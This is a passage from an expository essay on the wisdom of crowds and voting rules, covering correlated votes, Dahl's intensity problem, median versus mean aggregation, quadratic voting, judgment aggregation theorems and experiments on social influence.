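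Individuals can meet this standard even if they are rarely exactly right. Suppose each visitor to a fair guesses too low 45 per cent of the time, too high 45 per cent of the time, and correctly to the nearest pound 10 per cent of the time. Each visitor then has a 55 per cent chance of not guessing too low, and the same chance of not guessing too high. The median of 1,001 such guesses is wrong only if more than half are too low or more than half are too high, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

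Theorem 4 also implies that contradictions between the group's answers, like the one about greenhouse gases and Arctic ice, become very rare in large groups. If every answer is almost certainly true, the answers are almost certainly consistent.

Dietrich and List call these assumptions "very unrealistic". Different levels of skill are fairly easy to allow for, since the median still approaches certainty if people are competent on average in every situation. Common causes are a bigger problem. Theorem 5 deals with them by holding the whole situation fixed and requiring only that people *tend* to be competent. For medians, they must tend to be competent both at not guessing too low and at not guessing too high. Larger groups are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty unless people are competent in every situation.

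### The same correlation with different results

The correlation between pairs of votes doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Kaniovski considers three jurors who are each right with probability 0.75 and whose votes have a pairwise correlation of 0.2. Many patterns of voting fit that description.

| Pattern | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
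| Best case | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Worst case | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Independent votes, for comparison | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

In the worst case, in 30 per cent of trials only one juror in three is right and gets outvoted, so the majority is right less often than a single juror. In the best case, the majority is wrong only when every juror is wrong. Because no correct votes are outvoted, the majority is right more often than it would be with independent votes.

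Kaniovski also proves two theorems that seem to contradict each other. If the votes have no dependence beyond that between pairs, positive correlation makes a competent jury less accurate, and adding jurors can lower its accuracy until the jury is large enough. But if the votes follow the pattern closest to independent voting (by the sum of squared differences in probability), correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. Someone who has measured only competence and pairwise correlation can't tell which theorem applies.

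In *Odds Law*, a preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) proves that as a crowd grows, the majority's chance of being wrong approaches the probability that shared circumstances push competence below one half. The proof assumes that competence is never exactly one half. If circumstances never push it below one half, the majority's chance of being wrong still falls toward zero, but correlation slows the fall.

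Suppose competence is 0.55 in half of all situations and 0.95 in the rest. The correlation between votes is then 0.21, nearly nine times that in the misleading-evidence example, and the effective number of voters stays below five however large the crowd. Five independent voters with the same average competence, 0.75, would produce a correct majority 90 per cent of the time. But a crowd of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because each member is more likely to be right than wrong even in the harder situations. The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, and here that share nearly always stays above one half.

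The same test shows when an opinion leader is dangerous. Suppose the leader is right 60 per cent of the time, and so are voters when they think for themselves. If each voter has a 10 per cent chance of copying the leader, competence is 0.64 when the leader is right and 0.54 when the leader is wrong, so the majority in a very large crowd is nearly always right. If the chance of copying is 20 per cent, competence falls to 0.48 when the leader is wrong. The majority then makes all of the leader's mistakes and is right only 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter. The threshold is a one-in-six chance of copying. Raising the chance from 10 to 20 per cent increases the correlation between any two votes only from 0.01 to 0.04.

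### Voters who copy one another

Braha and de Aguiar model voters who begin with no information and pick up their opinions from others. A few leaders never change their minds, some supporting the correct option and some the wrong one. At each step, a randomly chosen voter consults a leader or another ordinary voter and adopts either the same opinion or the opposite one. The group votes after many such steps.

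If voters always copy and anyone can consult anyone, the correlation between two votes is 1 ÷ (number of leaders + 1), however many voters there are. With three leaders on the correct side and two on the wrong side, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and the correlation is one sixth. The formula for the final vote gives an infinite electorate about a 69 per cent chance of being right. With thirty leaders against twenty, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. The electorate's accuracy depends on the number of leaders because they are its independent sources.

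In every case that Braha and de Aguiar simulated, discussion made the majority less accurate than it would have been if voters had listened only to the leaders. If three leaders backed the right answer and two backed the wrong one, a huge electorate that listened only to them would almost always be right, because each voter would consult the leaders separately. Even after discussion, the majority was still more accurate than a single voter. Braha and de Aguiar prove that this holds for any odd-sized electorate in which everyone can consult everyone and voters end up right more often than not.

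Voters who sometimes adopt the opposite of what they hear also make the crowd less accurate. As the electorate grows, the accuracy of both the individual voter and the majority approaches that of a coin toss. With the same five leaders, 1,001 voters and a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite, each voter is right 52 per cent of the time. This decline depends on the number of leaders staying fixed, so that voters in a large town hear almost entirely from one another and repeated reversals gradually remove the leaders' information.

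The shape of the network also affected accuracy in the simulations. When a few people were very well connected, many voters copied them, which made votes more strongly correlated and majorities less accurate. Rings, where voters consult only their neighbours, produced weaker correlations and more accurate majorities. Braha and de Aguiar relate this to a 2017 result by Marcus Pivato, who showed that large electorates can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. Electorates can meet that condition when influence is mainly local. If each person's vote is correlated with those of only ten neighbours, almost every pair of votes in a town of 100,000 is uncorrelated.

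These voters copy conclusions without giving reasons, so the model doesn't cover discussions that bring out new evidence. AI voters can also have common influences. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, point out that AI agents often have overlapping training data and similar biases. With people, experimenters can deliberately create correlated answers by letting participants see one another's answers before giving their own.

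## Votes on what people want: strong and extreme preferences under equal weights

The jury theorems all depend on the voters' competence, which is their chance of picking the correct answer. If a village is choosing between a slate roof and a tile roof and everyone already knows the costs, voters are only stating a preference, so no answer is incorrect and competence has no meaning. A larger vote gives a more reliable picture of which roof most people want, but it doesn't show that the village should build that roof.

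Whether a measure would raise the group's total well-being may have a right answer, so the theorems could apply to votes on that question. But people who vote for what they want aren't answering it. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit of well-being from a measure and 40 would each lose 5. If everyone understands this and votes for their own interest, the measure passes by 60 to 40. The gains total 60 units and the losses 200, so the group loses 140 units overall.

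If we treat these votes as answers to the question about total well-being, only 40 per cent are right, so Condorcet's theorem works in reverse and larger groups are more likely to be wrong. A panel of 11 voters drawn at random from a large population with the same split would correctly reject the measure about a quarter of the time, and a panel of 1,001 almost never would.

### Judging a choice that has no right answer

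We can judge such a choice by the total of everyone's gains and losses, but also by its fairness, and the two can conflict. If 99 people gain 1 each and one person loses 50, the total rises by 49, but that person may reasonably object to losing so much so that everyone else can gain a little.

People also have to be willing to accept a decision. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagine two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, is too tired for bridge or a film, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to sit and chat. They write that some theorists would find it both fairer and more expedient to let him have his way, since he would do anything else grudgingly.

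Kendall and Carey worry that a political system that fails to get people's cooperation will be unstable and defeat its own aims. They don't think strong preferences should win just because they are strong. Their worry is sensible, but using it as a standard would favour whoever can cause the most trouble and give no protection to a minority that suffers badly but quietly.

### A mild majority against an intense minority

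The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic statement of the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He imagined a choice where a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. He wrote that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally might find it intolerable in this case. Kendall and Carey also quote him as writing that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". They quote Henry Mayo too, who conceded in 1960 that, if the problem is put in such artificial terms, letting a lukewarm majority overrule nearly as many passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play. By their account, Mayo thought that this situation would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities.

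Counting every vote equally can also fail when there is no permanent minority. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) describe a hypothetical town deciding whether to build a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 people, mostly the elderly and families with young children, and 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority blocks the park, and the town forgoes a net benefit of $978,000.

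Taking turns in the majority doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, two groups gain 100 each from every project and the third loses 300. The two groups that gain always vote in favour, so every project passes. After three projects, with each group losing once, every group has gained 200 and lost 300, which leaves it 100 worse off.

A two-thirds threshold would stop the measure in the 60/40 example. But it would also stop a measure that left 60 people better off by 5 each and 40 people worse off by 1 each, which would raise the total by 260. The threshold protects every large minority, including those that hardly care. Dahl considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate, and found that neither solved the problem. Reading notes on his book at adambrown.info quote his conclusion: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through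 constitutional or procedural rules". According to the notes, he thought American democracy lasts because most citizens and their elected representatives agree on important values.

These totals assume that we can compare one person's well-being with another's. If one of the 40 losers reports a loss of 5 and one of the 60 gainers reports a gain of 1, the loser may simply use bigger numbers. Dahl admitted that he was perplexed about what could justify claims about intensity. In a reply to his book, Douglas Morgan called this perplexity "peculiar". Opinion polls can ask people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly", but Kendall and Carey thought the answers were unlikely to measure intensity in a way that a political system could use.

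The objection rules out precise totals, but some decisions need only a rough comparison. In the 60/40 example, the measure lowers the total as long as a loser's unit is worth more than 0.3 of a gainer's unit. Someone unsure of the exact ratio may still be confident that it is above 0.3 if, for example, the 60 would get slightly shorter journeys and the 40 would lose their homes. Money gives a common unit, as in the park example, but a poor family may be willing to pay less than a rich one even if the poor family would benefit more from the park.

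### Why exaggeration pays when a group takes the mean

When people vote with a number instead of a yes or no, averaging their answers gives more influence to those who name extreme numbers. Galton warned against this in "One Vote, One Value", a letter published in *Nature* on 28 February 1907, a week before *Vox Populi*. He was thinking of juries that set damages and councils that decide on grants, where he believed each member should have equal authority. Karl Pearson, in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his Galton biography, quotes the complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

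Anyone can get the same extra power as a sincere crank by pretending to hold an extreme view. Suppose the five members of the village committee want to spend 9, 9, 12, 14 and 36 thousand pounds on the hall roof, and the committee will spend the mean of whatever they write down. If they are all honest, it spends 16 thousand. If the others stay honest, the member who wants 14 can get exactly that by writing 4, and the member who wants 36 can get it by writing 136.

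The other members have no reason to keep writing the number they actually want. In each row of this table, no member could move the mean closer to what they want by writing a different number.

| Highest figure allowed | What the members write | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0, 0, 0, 20, 50 | 14 |
| 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20 |
| 200 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 180 | 36 |

The members want the same things in every row, but raising the limit printed on the form more than doubles the committee's spending. With a high enough limit, the member with the most extreme wish gets it in full. People would have the same incentive if the numbers they reported set the goal of an automated policy-maker.

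In a second letter, in March 1907, Galton defended his preference for the median. He pointed out that leaving out one answer moves the median by only half a place in the order, but can change the mean of a small group a great deal. At a scientific meeting in Dover in 1899, he had already described how a jury could estimate its median without asking anyone for a figure. As *Statistical Investigations* explains, the jury picks two sums and holds three shows of hands, for less than the lower sum, for something between the two, and for more than the higher one. Galton then estimated the median by assuming that opinions follow the bell-shaped normal curve.

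If 20 per cent of a group want to award less than £100 and 30 per cent want to award more than £200, a normal curve fitted to those figures puts the median at about £162. A juror who would award a million pounds counts the same as any other juror who would award more than £200.

### Moulin's result on honest reporting

The median also removes the reason to lie. If the honest answers are 9, 9, 12, 14 and 36, the median is 12. The member who wants 14 would like a higher figure, but writing 50 would leave the median at 12, and writing 10 would lower it to 10. The members who want 9 can't lower it by writing zero.

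The economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have this property in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). The earlier Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem had shown that if voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, either one person decides everything or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Moulin limited what voters might want by assuming that their preferences are single-peaked. This means each person likes one amount best, and likes other amounts less and less as those amounts move away from it in either direction. Each voter reports only that best amount, the peak.

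Moulin looked for rules that are strategy-proof, which means that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their peak. He also required that the rules treat all voters alike and never choose an amount if another would make someone happier and no one less happy. The rules that meet these requirements all add fixed ballots, one fewer than the number of voters, and take the median of all the ballots, fixed and real.

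For the five-member committee, this means four fixed ballots. If two are at zero and two are at a very high figure, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, 12. If all four are at zero, the committee always spends the lowest amount any member wants, here 9. A group can therefore build in a bias towards caution without giving anyone a reason to lie.

The table of exaggerated reports also fits this pattern. When everyone exaggerates and the limit is 100, the mean of the reports equals the median of the five true wishes and four fixed ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Averaging then works as a kind of median, although nobody chose the fixed ballots on purpose.

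Some preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the member who wants to spend 36 thinks a cheap repair is a waste of money, and would rather spend very little than 12. If she writes zero instead of 36, the median falls from 12 to 9, which she prefers.

The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If 60 people want to spend nothing on a park and 40 desperately want to spend £10 each, the median is zero, and it would still be zero if the 40 cared a hundred times as much. The same insensitivity keeps Galton's cranks from dominating the result.

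The mean doesn't properly measure how strongly members feel either. A member who wants £36,000 may hardly mind if the committee spends less, while a member who wants £12,000 may care a great deal about spending exactly that amount.

### Buying votes at a rising price

Some ancient assemblies let people express how much they cared. Posner and Weyl describe how the Spartans voted by shouting, while judges shut in a nearby house decided how loud each shout was. An intense minority could drown out a half-hearted majority. But shouting takes almost no effort, so people could shout loudly for things they didn't much want. Posner and Weyl suggest that the fear of being seen doing so may have discouraged this.

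Quadratic voting, as described in Lalley and Weyl's *Quadratic Voting* (2018), gives every voter a stock of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions. On each decision, voters can buy as many votes as their credits allow, for or against, and the number of credits required is the square of the number of votes. Unspent credits remain available for later decisions. Lalley and Weyl argue that under one person, one vote, people can't give up influence on issues they don't care about to gain more on issues they do.

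In the 60/40 example, suppose each gainer values the measure at 100 credits, each loser would give up 500 to stop it, and everyone believes each vote they buy has a 1 in 50 chance of changing the result. An extra vote is then worth 2 credits to a gainer and 10 to a loser.

| Votes bought | Total price | Price of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
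| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 |

A gainer buys one vote, because the second would cost 3 credits and is worth only 2. A loser buys five, because the fifth costs 9 and the sixth would cost 11. The measure fails by 200 votes to 60, and the margin of 140 votes matches the net loss of 140 units that the group would have suffered if it had passed.

The people who would have gained from the measure still lose out. In Posner and Weyl's version, voters pay in money and get the proceeds back in equal shares. The voters would pay 1,060 altogether and get 10.6 each. A gainer who paid 1 would come out 9.6 ahead, far less than the 100 the measure was worth to them. Quadratic voting picks the outcome with the larger total value, but it doesn't fully compensate the people who preferred the other one.

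Charging the square of the number of votes makes the price of the next vote rise roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so someone who cares five times as much buys about five times as many votes. In general, if v votes cost v to the power a, the number a person buys is proportional to their stake raised to the power 1 ÷ (a − 1). The table shows the result for a measure that gives 60 people a gain of 1 each. It allows fractions of a vote and scales each count so that a gainer has one vote.

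| Price of v votes | 40 people lose 1.3 each (total rises by 8) | 40 people lose 2 each (total falls by 20) |
|---|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | Fails, 60 to 68 | Fails, 60 to 160 |
| v squared | Passes, 60 to 52 | Fails, 60 to 80 |
| v cubed | Passes, 60 to 46 | Passes, 60 to 57 |
| One vote each | Passes, 60 to 40 | Passes, 60 to 40 |

Only the squared price gives the right result in both cases. Lalley and Weyl prove that it always picks the option with the larger total, and that no other price rule does. As the price approaches a flat rate per vote, the person who cares most decides the outcome, while an increasingly steep price leads everyone to buy one vote, which produces ordinary majority rule.

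Lalley and Weyl, who want the method to succeed, give an encouraging summary of its trials. In laboratory experiments, participants didn't behave quite as game theory predicts, but they bought votes roughly in proportion to what they had at stake. The results were much closer to the best possible total than those of one person, one vote. Researchers have also used the method in opinion surveys, where Lalley and Weyl report significant improvements over existing ways of asking people what they want.

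Neither setting is much like an election. Survey participants decide nothing, so they have little reason to lie or organise. Lalley and Weyl call political uses "far more speculative" and advise against them without more experiments on a smaller scale. Weyl has also had a financial interest in quadratic voting. He and Posner founded Collective Decision Engines to sell it, and the research group MEDLab notes that Weyl and his collaborators patented it through the company.

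### Misjudged influence, collusion and wealth

The main condition for Lalley and Weyl's result, stated in their abstract, is that the value people place on a vote must be proportional to what they would gain by changing the outcome. This requires everyone to have the same belief about how likely a vote is to change the outcome. In the example, all the voters thought the chance was 1 in 50. They were wrong, since no single vote could have overturned a margin of 140, but this did no harm because both sides made the same mistake.

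The result can change if the losers are more pessimistic. Suppose they think the chance is only 1 in 200. An extra vote is worth 2.5 credits to each of them, so they buy one vote each and the measure passes by 60 to 40. A minority that has lost many earlier votes may well be this pessimistic, and it is the kind of group that quadratic voting is supposed to help.

Lalley and Weyl reply that the method works well even when voters don't share the same belief. They show that if voters are rational and their stakes are drawn independently from a known distribution, the loss of well-being shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of voters. They also cite numerical work on smaller groups, in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few per cent of the best possible total, while one person, one vote could lose nearly all of it. Those models leave out the pessimistic minority, since rational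 voters who know the distribution don't make that mistake. Weyl has studied less rational voters separately, using approximations, and reports that the losses are still usually very small.

Collusion is a problem because a voter's first few votes use few credits. If the 60 gainers agree to buy four votes each, they have 240 votes and beat the losers' 200. Each gainer spends 16 credits to secure a measure worth 100. None of them would buy four votes without the agreement, because the fourth takes 7 credits and is worth only 2. The losers could make a similar agreement, but then the result would depend partly on which side was better organised. A voter with two identities would also have an advantage, since five votes take 25 credits under one name but only 13 if she splits them two and three between two names.

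Wealth matters if people pay for votes with money. Suppose two people would be equally upset by a measure, but a pound means five times as much to the poorer one. The richer one will buy five times as many votes. Posner and Weyl argue that the usual taboo against buying votes reflects the harm that money does under ordinary majority rule, and that quadratic voting would lead to more equitable results than the present system. Giving everyone an equal number of credits that they can't buy or sell addresses the problem more directly, and Lalley and Weyl prefer this version.

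But equal credits bring back the problem of comparing people's well-being. Someone who cares desperately about every issue gets the same total influence as someone who cares a little about each. How voters spend their credits shows which issues matter most to each of them, but not who has the most to lose. Lalley and Weyl assume that society considers the distribution of credits fair, and they define the best outcome as the one with the highest total value in credits. Dahl's claim that no procedure can solve the intensity problem therefore partly holds, because quadratic voting lets people express how much they care only in a unit whose fairness the group has to agree on beforehand.

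### Votes on linked questions

Quadratic voting, as described here, settles one yes-or-no question at a time. Groups often have to settle several connected questions, and their answers can contradict one another, as in the example about greenhouse gases and Arctic ice. Dietrich and List also give a numerical example in which three experts forecast a country's economy. All three agree that GDP equals productivity (GDP per worker) times the number of workers.

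| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the group's are not. The median productivity and the median number of workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The means are also inconsistent, since 103 thousand times 30 million is 3,090 billion, which differs from the mean GDP. A council that votes separately on how many bus drivers to employ, how much to pay each of them and how much to spend on their wages can also get inconsistent results, even though its members are expressing preferences rather than estimates.

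Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 shows that the fault doesn't lie with these two rules in particular. It applies whenever some set of three or more answers is contradictory but would stop being so if we removed any one of them. In such cases, no rule can meet all six of these conditions:

- **Universality:** the rule accepts any combination of answers, as long as each person's own answers are consistent.
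- **Collective rationality:** the group's answers are consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who gave which answers.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** if the group splits between two sets of answers, the rule doesn't favour either set.
- **Issuewise independence:** the group's answer to each question depends only on what people answered to that question.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if one more person adopts the group's answers, the group's answers don't change.

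Dietrich and List think that the first four conditions are hard to give up. The last two look less important, and the mean already breaks the last one. In the village committee, the mean was 16. If a member changed her answer from 9 to 16 to agree with the group, the mean would rise to 17.4.

Theorem 2 shows that a rule must satisfy both of these conditions if it accepts every consistent set of answers and gives nobody an opportunity to manipulate it. For example, if the group's GDP figure depended on what people wrote about productivity, somebody could misreport productivity to change the group's GDP figure.

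Theorem 3 follows from the first two. For linked questions of this kind, no rule can be immune to manipulation and also meet the first four conditions. People won't necessarily manipulate the result whenever they could, since they would need to know roughly what the others will answer, and some care about being honest. None of the three theorems assumes the questions have right answers, so they apply to what people want as well as what they believe.

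One remedy is to vote only on some questions, which Dietrich and List call premises, and calculate the other answers from the results. If the experts take the median for productivity and for the number of workers, they get 106 thousand and 26 million, and multiplying gives a GDP of 2,756 billion. The answers are consistent, and nobody can pull either premise towards their own view by misreporting it.

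Someone who cares mainly about GDP can still manipulate the result. Expert 2 believes GDP will be 3,393 billion, well above the group's figure. If she claims productivity will be 116 thousand instead of 87 thousand, the median rises to 116 thousand and the calculated GDP to 3,016 billion.

The choice of premises also affects the answers. If the experts vote on GDP and the number of workers and calculate productivity from those figures, they get about 111,500 euros per worker instead of 106,000. This isn't a problem when some questions are clearly more basic than others. In a budget they often aren't, and then whoever chooses the premises has some control over the result.

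Groups can also avoid contradictions if their members line up in the same order on every question, because the same person is then in the middle each time and her answers are consistent. The experts in the table don't line up like this, since Expert 1 has the highest figure for productivity and the lowest for the number of workers.

### The case for equal weights

Jeremy Waldron's *Five to Four* (2014), an article about voting on courts, lists three common defences of majority decisions in a democracy: they are efficient, they are a way of reaching the objectively best decision, and they respect political equality. The second defence does not apply to pure preferences, but the other two do.

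Political equality doesn't depend on how much well-being a vote produces. If the 40 losers in the example had more votes because they cared more, the 60 gainers could complain that the state was treating their wishes as less important. Supporters of quadratic voting can answer that all voters get the same number of credits and exchange them for votes at the same rates, so the gainers had an equal opportunity to influence the result and chose to use less of it. Whether equal votes matter more than equal opportunity to influence the result is a moral question that can't be settled mathematically.

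In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives an answer, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. The theorem assumes that voters can only choose a side or abstain. If we accept these conditions, majority rule makes the best use of that information, but the theorem does not settle whether voters should be able to give more information.

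With equal weights, nobody has to decide whose preferences are the most intense. Posner and Weyl themselves describe how majorities have used temporary control to redraw districts, censor opponents and take away minorities' votes. A majority that could also set voting weights would have another way to weaken its opponents. Equal votes are also simple enough to count that anyone can check the result, and when there are only two options, voters have no reason to lie about which one they prefer.

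How much well-being a group gives up for these advantages depends on how close the vote is. A majority decision lowers total well-being only if the ratio of the losers' average stake to the winners' is greater than the ratio of winners to losers. The losers would have to care more than four times as much as the winners in a vote of 80 to 20, but 5 per cent more would be enough in a vote of 51 to 49. If nobody knows which side cares more, the majority's choice is the best guess at which option gives the higher total. The case for departing from equal weights is strongest when a vote is close and there is good evidence that the losing side has much more at stake, as when a slightly shorter journey for some people means that others lose their homes.

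## Laboratory experiments on independence, influence and weighting

In an experiment, researchers can control who sees whose answers and check the group's answer against the truth. This lets them test what the mathematics leaves open, such as how well people's errors cancel out in practice and whether people do better when they know what others think.

### A thousand questions

Most experiments on crowds use only a few questions. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports an experiment with 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subject areas. Participants estimated the populations of countries, named breeds of dog, followed a ball hidden under a cup and predicted Academy Award winners. The 1,707 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and they gave about 510,000 answers. The crowd's answer was the median on numerical questions and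 the most common choice on multiple-choice questions.

On single questions, the crowd's average rank was the 66th percentile of individuals for numerical answers and the 60th for multiple choice. The multiple-choice figure is low partly because of ties. If the crowd and 80 per cent of individuals choose the right option, the crowd beats only the 20 per cent who were wrong and ties with the rest, which puts it at the 60th percentile.

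The crowd ranked much higher when the researchers scored all 20 questions in a subject area together, as its consistency would suggest, but the size of the improvement depended on whether the area had experts. The crowd's rank rose by only 13 points for population estimates, which some people were reliably good at, compared with 32 points for product prices, which hardly anyone was reliably good at guessing.

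The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see different information about other people's answers.

| What participants saw | Crowd's rank, numerical | Average relative error, numerical | Crowd's rank, multiple choice | Crowd right, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 0.17 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 59 | 71% |
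| Consensus so far | 63 | 0.19 | 57 | 67% |

Simoiu and colleagues conclude that seeing the consensus made the crowd less accurate, while the other two kinds of information did not significantly change its rank. The evidence is clearest for multiple-choice questions. On numerical questions, the consensus group ranked lower than the group that saw none of this information, but its average relative error was also lower, so it did worse on one measure and better on the other.

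The harm seems to come from bad starts. The first three people to answer a question saw no one else's answers, so whether they began well was a matter of luck. When they began badly, later participants who saw the consensus stayed close to it and the crowd didn't recover, even though the screen showed how few answers the consensus was based on. Crowds that saw three individual answers did recover. Another experiment, *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, also found that people follow an average of others' estimates substantially more than a list of the same estimates.

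### When people revise their guesses

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on social influence with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for each estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, with more for closer estimates. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing about the others' answers. Every group answered two questions under each condition.

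The ordinary mean was inaccurate even before participants saw one another's guesses. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first guesses was 2,644, while the median was 130. Because a few guesses were very high, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess in only 21 per cent of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back, so that a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. The geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess in 77 per cent of cases.

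When students saw one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. When the 12 estimates were put in order, the truth was also about one place further from the middle than in groups that saw no one else's estimates. The students still became more confident. Someone taking advice from such a group would see confident people in close agreement and could easily believe that the truth lay within their narrow range.

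The psychologist Simon Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the students' individual estimates had improved. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and pointed out that it follows from an identity in which the members' average squared error equals the crowd's squared error plus the variance of the members' estimates. If the crowd's squared error is 4 and the variance falls from 14 to 5, the members' average squared error falls from 18 to 9, although the crowd is no closer to the truth.

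Both sides are right, depending on who uses the answers. If each student has to act on their own estimate, seeing other people's estimates clearly helps. An official who only wants the group's average gains nothing from the exchange, and she loses sight of wide disagreement that would have given her reason to be careful.

The finding that the group itself didn't improve is less certain. It comes from six questions put to students at one university. For all six, the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low, while the ordinary mean that some students saw was too high. Seeing the ordinary mean pulled their guesses upwards, and Lorenz and colleagues report that the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw that mean. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the lack of improvement surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005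 that feedback improved accuracy in the Delphi method, where people give anonymous estimates, see feedback on the group's answers and then revise their own.

### Who has the influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, varied whose estimates each person could see, whereas in Zurich every student could see the same information. They put people into 34 online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities, such as the number of calories in a meal, and then revise their estimates. People were randomly assigned to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. In both networks, people saw their contacts' estimates before revising their own. Everyone in the decentralised network had the same number of contacts, while one person in the centralised network had far more influence than the others. The control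 group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's, so the researchers could separate the effect of influence from the effect of thinking again.

The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that the group's accuracy in the centralised networks depended only on how accurate the people at the centre were.

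Influence can improve the average guess if accurate people change their minds less than others do. Suppose three neighbours guess that a new hall roof will cost £5,000, £6,000 and £10,000, and it actually costs £11,000. Each neighbour sees the average of the other two guesses.

| Who moves halfway towards the others | New guesses | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5, 6, 10 | 7 |
| Everybody | 6.5, 6.75, 7.75 | 7 |
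| Everybody except the most accurate | 6.5, 6.75, 10 | 7.75 |
| Everybody except the least accurate | 5, 6.75, 7.75 | 6.5 |

If everybody moves the same proportion of the way toward the group's mean, the mean stays the same. If the neighbour who guessed 10 has good reason to be sure and stays put, she gets more weight in the final average without anyone deciding to give it to her. The same process makes the average less accurate if the most stubborn member is the least accurate. In a centralised network, the person at the centre gets extra weight regardless of how much she knows.

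Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, accordingly calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of the crowd. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that whether decentralisation helps depends on how the first guesses are distributed. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. Groups did better with equal influence when the guesses were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but with unequal influence when there was a long tail of very high guesses, as there was for most of the questions.

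The village committee's estimates of 9, 9, 12, 14 and 36 thousand pounds show how this can happen. Their mean was 16 thousand, and the bill was 11 thousand. Suppose discussion gives one member, chosen at random, extra weight, so that the group's answer becomes a third of her estimate plus two thirds of the mean.

| Member with extra influence wrote | Group's answer | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (two members) | 13.7 | 2.7 |
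| 12 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 15.3 | 4.3 |
| 36 | 22.7 | 11.7 |

The plain mean misses by 5. Unequal influence reduces the error in four cases out of five, because the influential person is probably not the one with the wild guess. Almaatouq and colleagues measure success in their model by this kind of probability, but they acknowledge that another measure could give a different answer. Here, the expected squared error rises from 25 to about 36.5 because the error in the fifth case is so large. The committee could also have used the median, which misses by only 1 and does not require anyone to dominate the discussion.

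### Answering one after another

In many real situations, people answer in turn and can't revise their answers. Frey and van de Rijt (2021) tested this with yes-or-no style questions in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. A European University Institute summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), describes laboratory groups of 10 to 14 people who answered 30 questions with two options each. Some questions asked which of two shapes was larger, and others were about art, history, equations or geometry. In one condition people could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option, and in the other they couldn't.

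Frey and van de Rijt's main analysis covered the 25 questions that most people answered correctly on their own. Over eight sessions, independent voters produced a correct majority 179 times out of 200, according to the session totals in their appendix. Voters who could see earlier answers produced one 160 times. Yet individual voters were right more often when they could see earlier answers.

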